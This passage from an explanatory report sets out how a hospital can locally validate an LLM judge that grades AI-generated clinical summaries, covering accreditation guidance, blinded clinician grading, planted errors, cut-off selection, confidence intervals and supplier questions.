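### Official guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). Its high-level recommendations include validating tools locally before deployment and monitoring them continuously (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*). *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, a 2026 commentary in *JAMA*, lists more specific steps, such as asking suppliers for data on bias, using representative test data and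 repeating bias audits regularly. The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification for hospitals that can show they have such safeguards (24x7, *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification*).

An LLM judge is an AI tool, so the advice on local validation applies to it as much as to the summariser. That advice is general, so the hospital has to decide how many summaries to test and how many errors to tolerate.

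### A local check

The hospital should first write down what the judge is for and what result would be good enough. Liao and Chen advise fixing the measures and thresholds in advance, because a team that looks at the results first can usually find a statistic on which the judge does well.

The sample should cover every specialty and setting in which clinicians will read the summaries. Lin's (2026) conference notes, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, describe a pilot at Hartford in which the hospital team was delighted with its chart summaries, but use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions arose because emergency and primary care physicians got summaries from the same prompt, although they need different details. A hospital that deliberately includes extra cases from small specialties has to weight them back down when it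 calculates an overall average.

At least two clinicians should grade each summary independently, with the source record open and without seeing the judge's score or the summariser's name. For 200 summaries at ten minutes each, two clinicians would need about 67 hours in total. One clinician's opinion is a weak standard, even for the narrower question of whether a judge's flag is justified. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten outside clinicians answered that question and agreed with one another at only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1.

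The results should show each attribute separately, since an average can hide a weakness on completeness. For pass/fail decisions, the results should also include the counts of true flags, false flags, missed faults and correct passes.

Clinicians overlook omissions too, so the hospital should also test the judge on summaries with planted errors, especially dangerous ones such as a deleted allergy, a stopped drug listed as current, a tenfold dose or a relative's illness attributed to the patient. The hospital can also use these summaries to test for biases such as scoring longer summaries higher.

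The hospital should then choose its cut-off on one part of the local sample and measure the error rates on the rest. A practical cut-off flags only as many summaries as staff have time to review. Liao and Chen recommend this kind of cut-off for models that predict patients' risk, and advise fixing it before the final test. Error rates measured on small samples are imprecise. The first judge's false-alarm rate of 6.2%, measured on 112 sound notes, has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 12.3%, which would mean 22 to 86 false flags on 700 sound notes.

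A hospital has reason to repeat the check whenever the judge's model, the judge's prompt or the summariser changes. Epic recommends installing a specific release of its evaluation software so that an update can't change the judge unexpectedly, but the hospital also has to keep the model it connects at a fixed version. After a change to the judge, the hospital can test it on summaries that clinicians have already graded. A new summariser makes different mistakes, so clinicians have to grade a fresh sample.

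A supplier may offer its own test results instead. Fox and colleagues suggest asking which type of error the supplier measured, how it established the right answers, what the false-alarm rate was, and whether it has published the grader. The reported error rate can differ severalfold depending on these details. In one study they cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.
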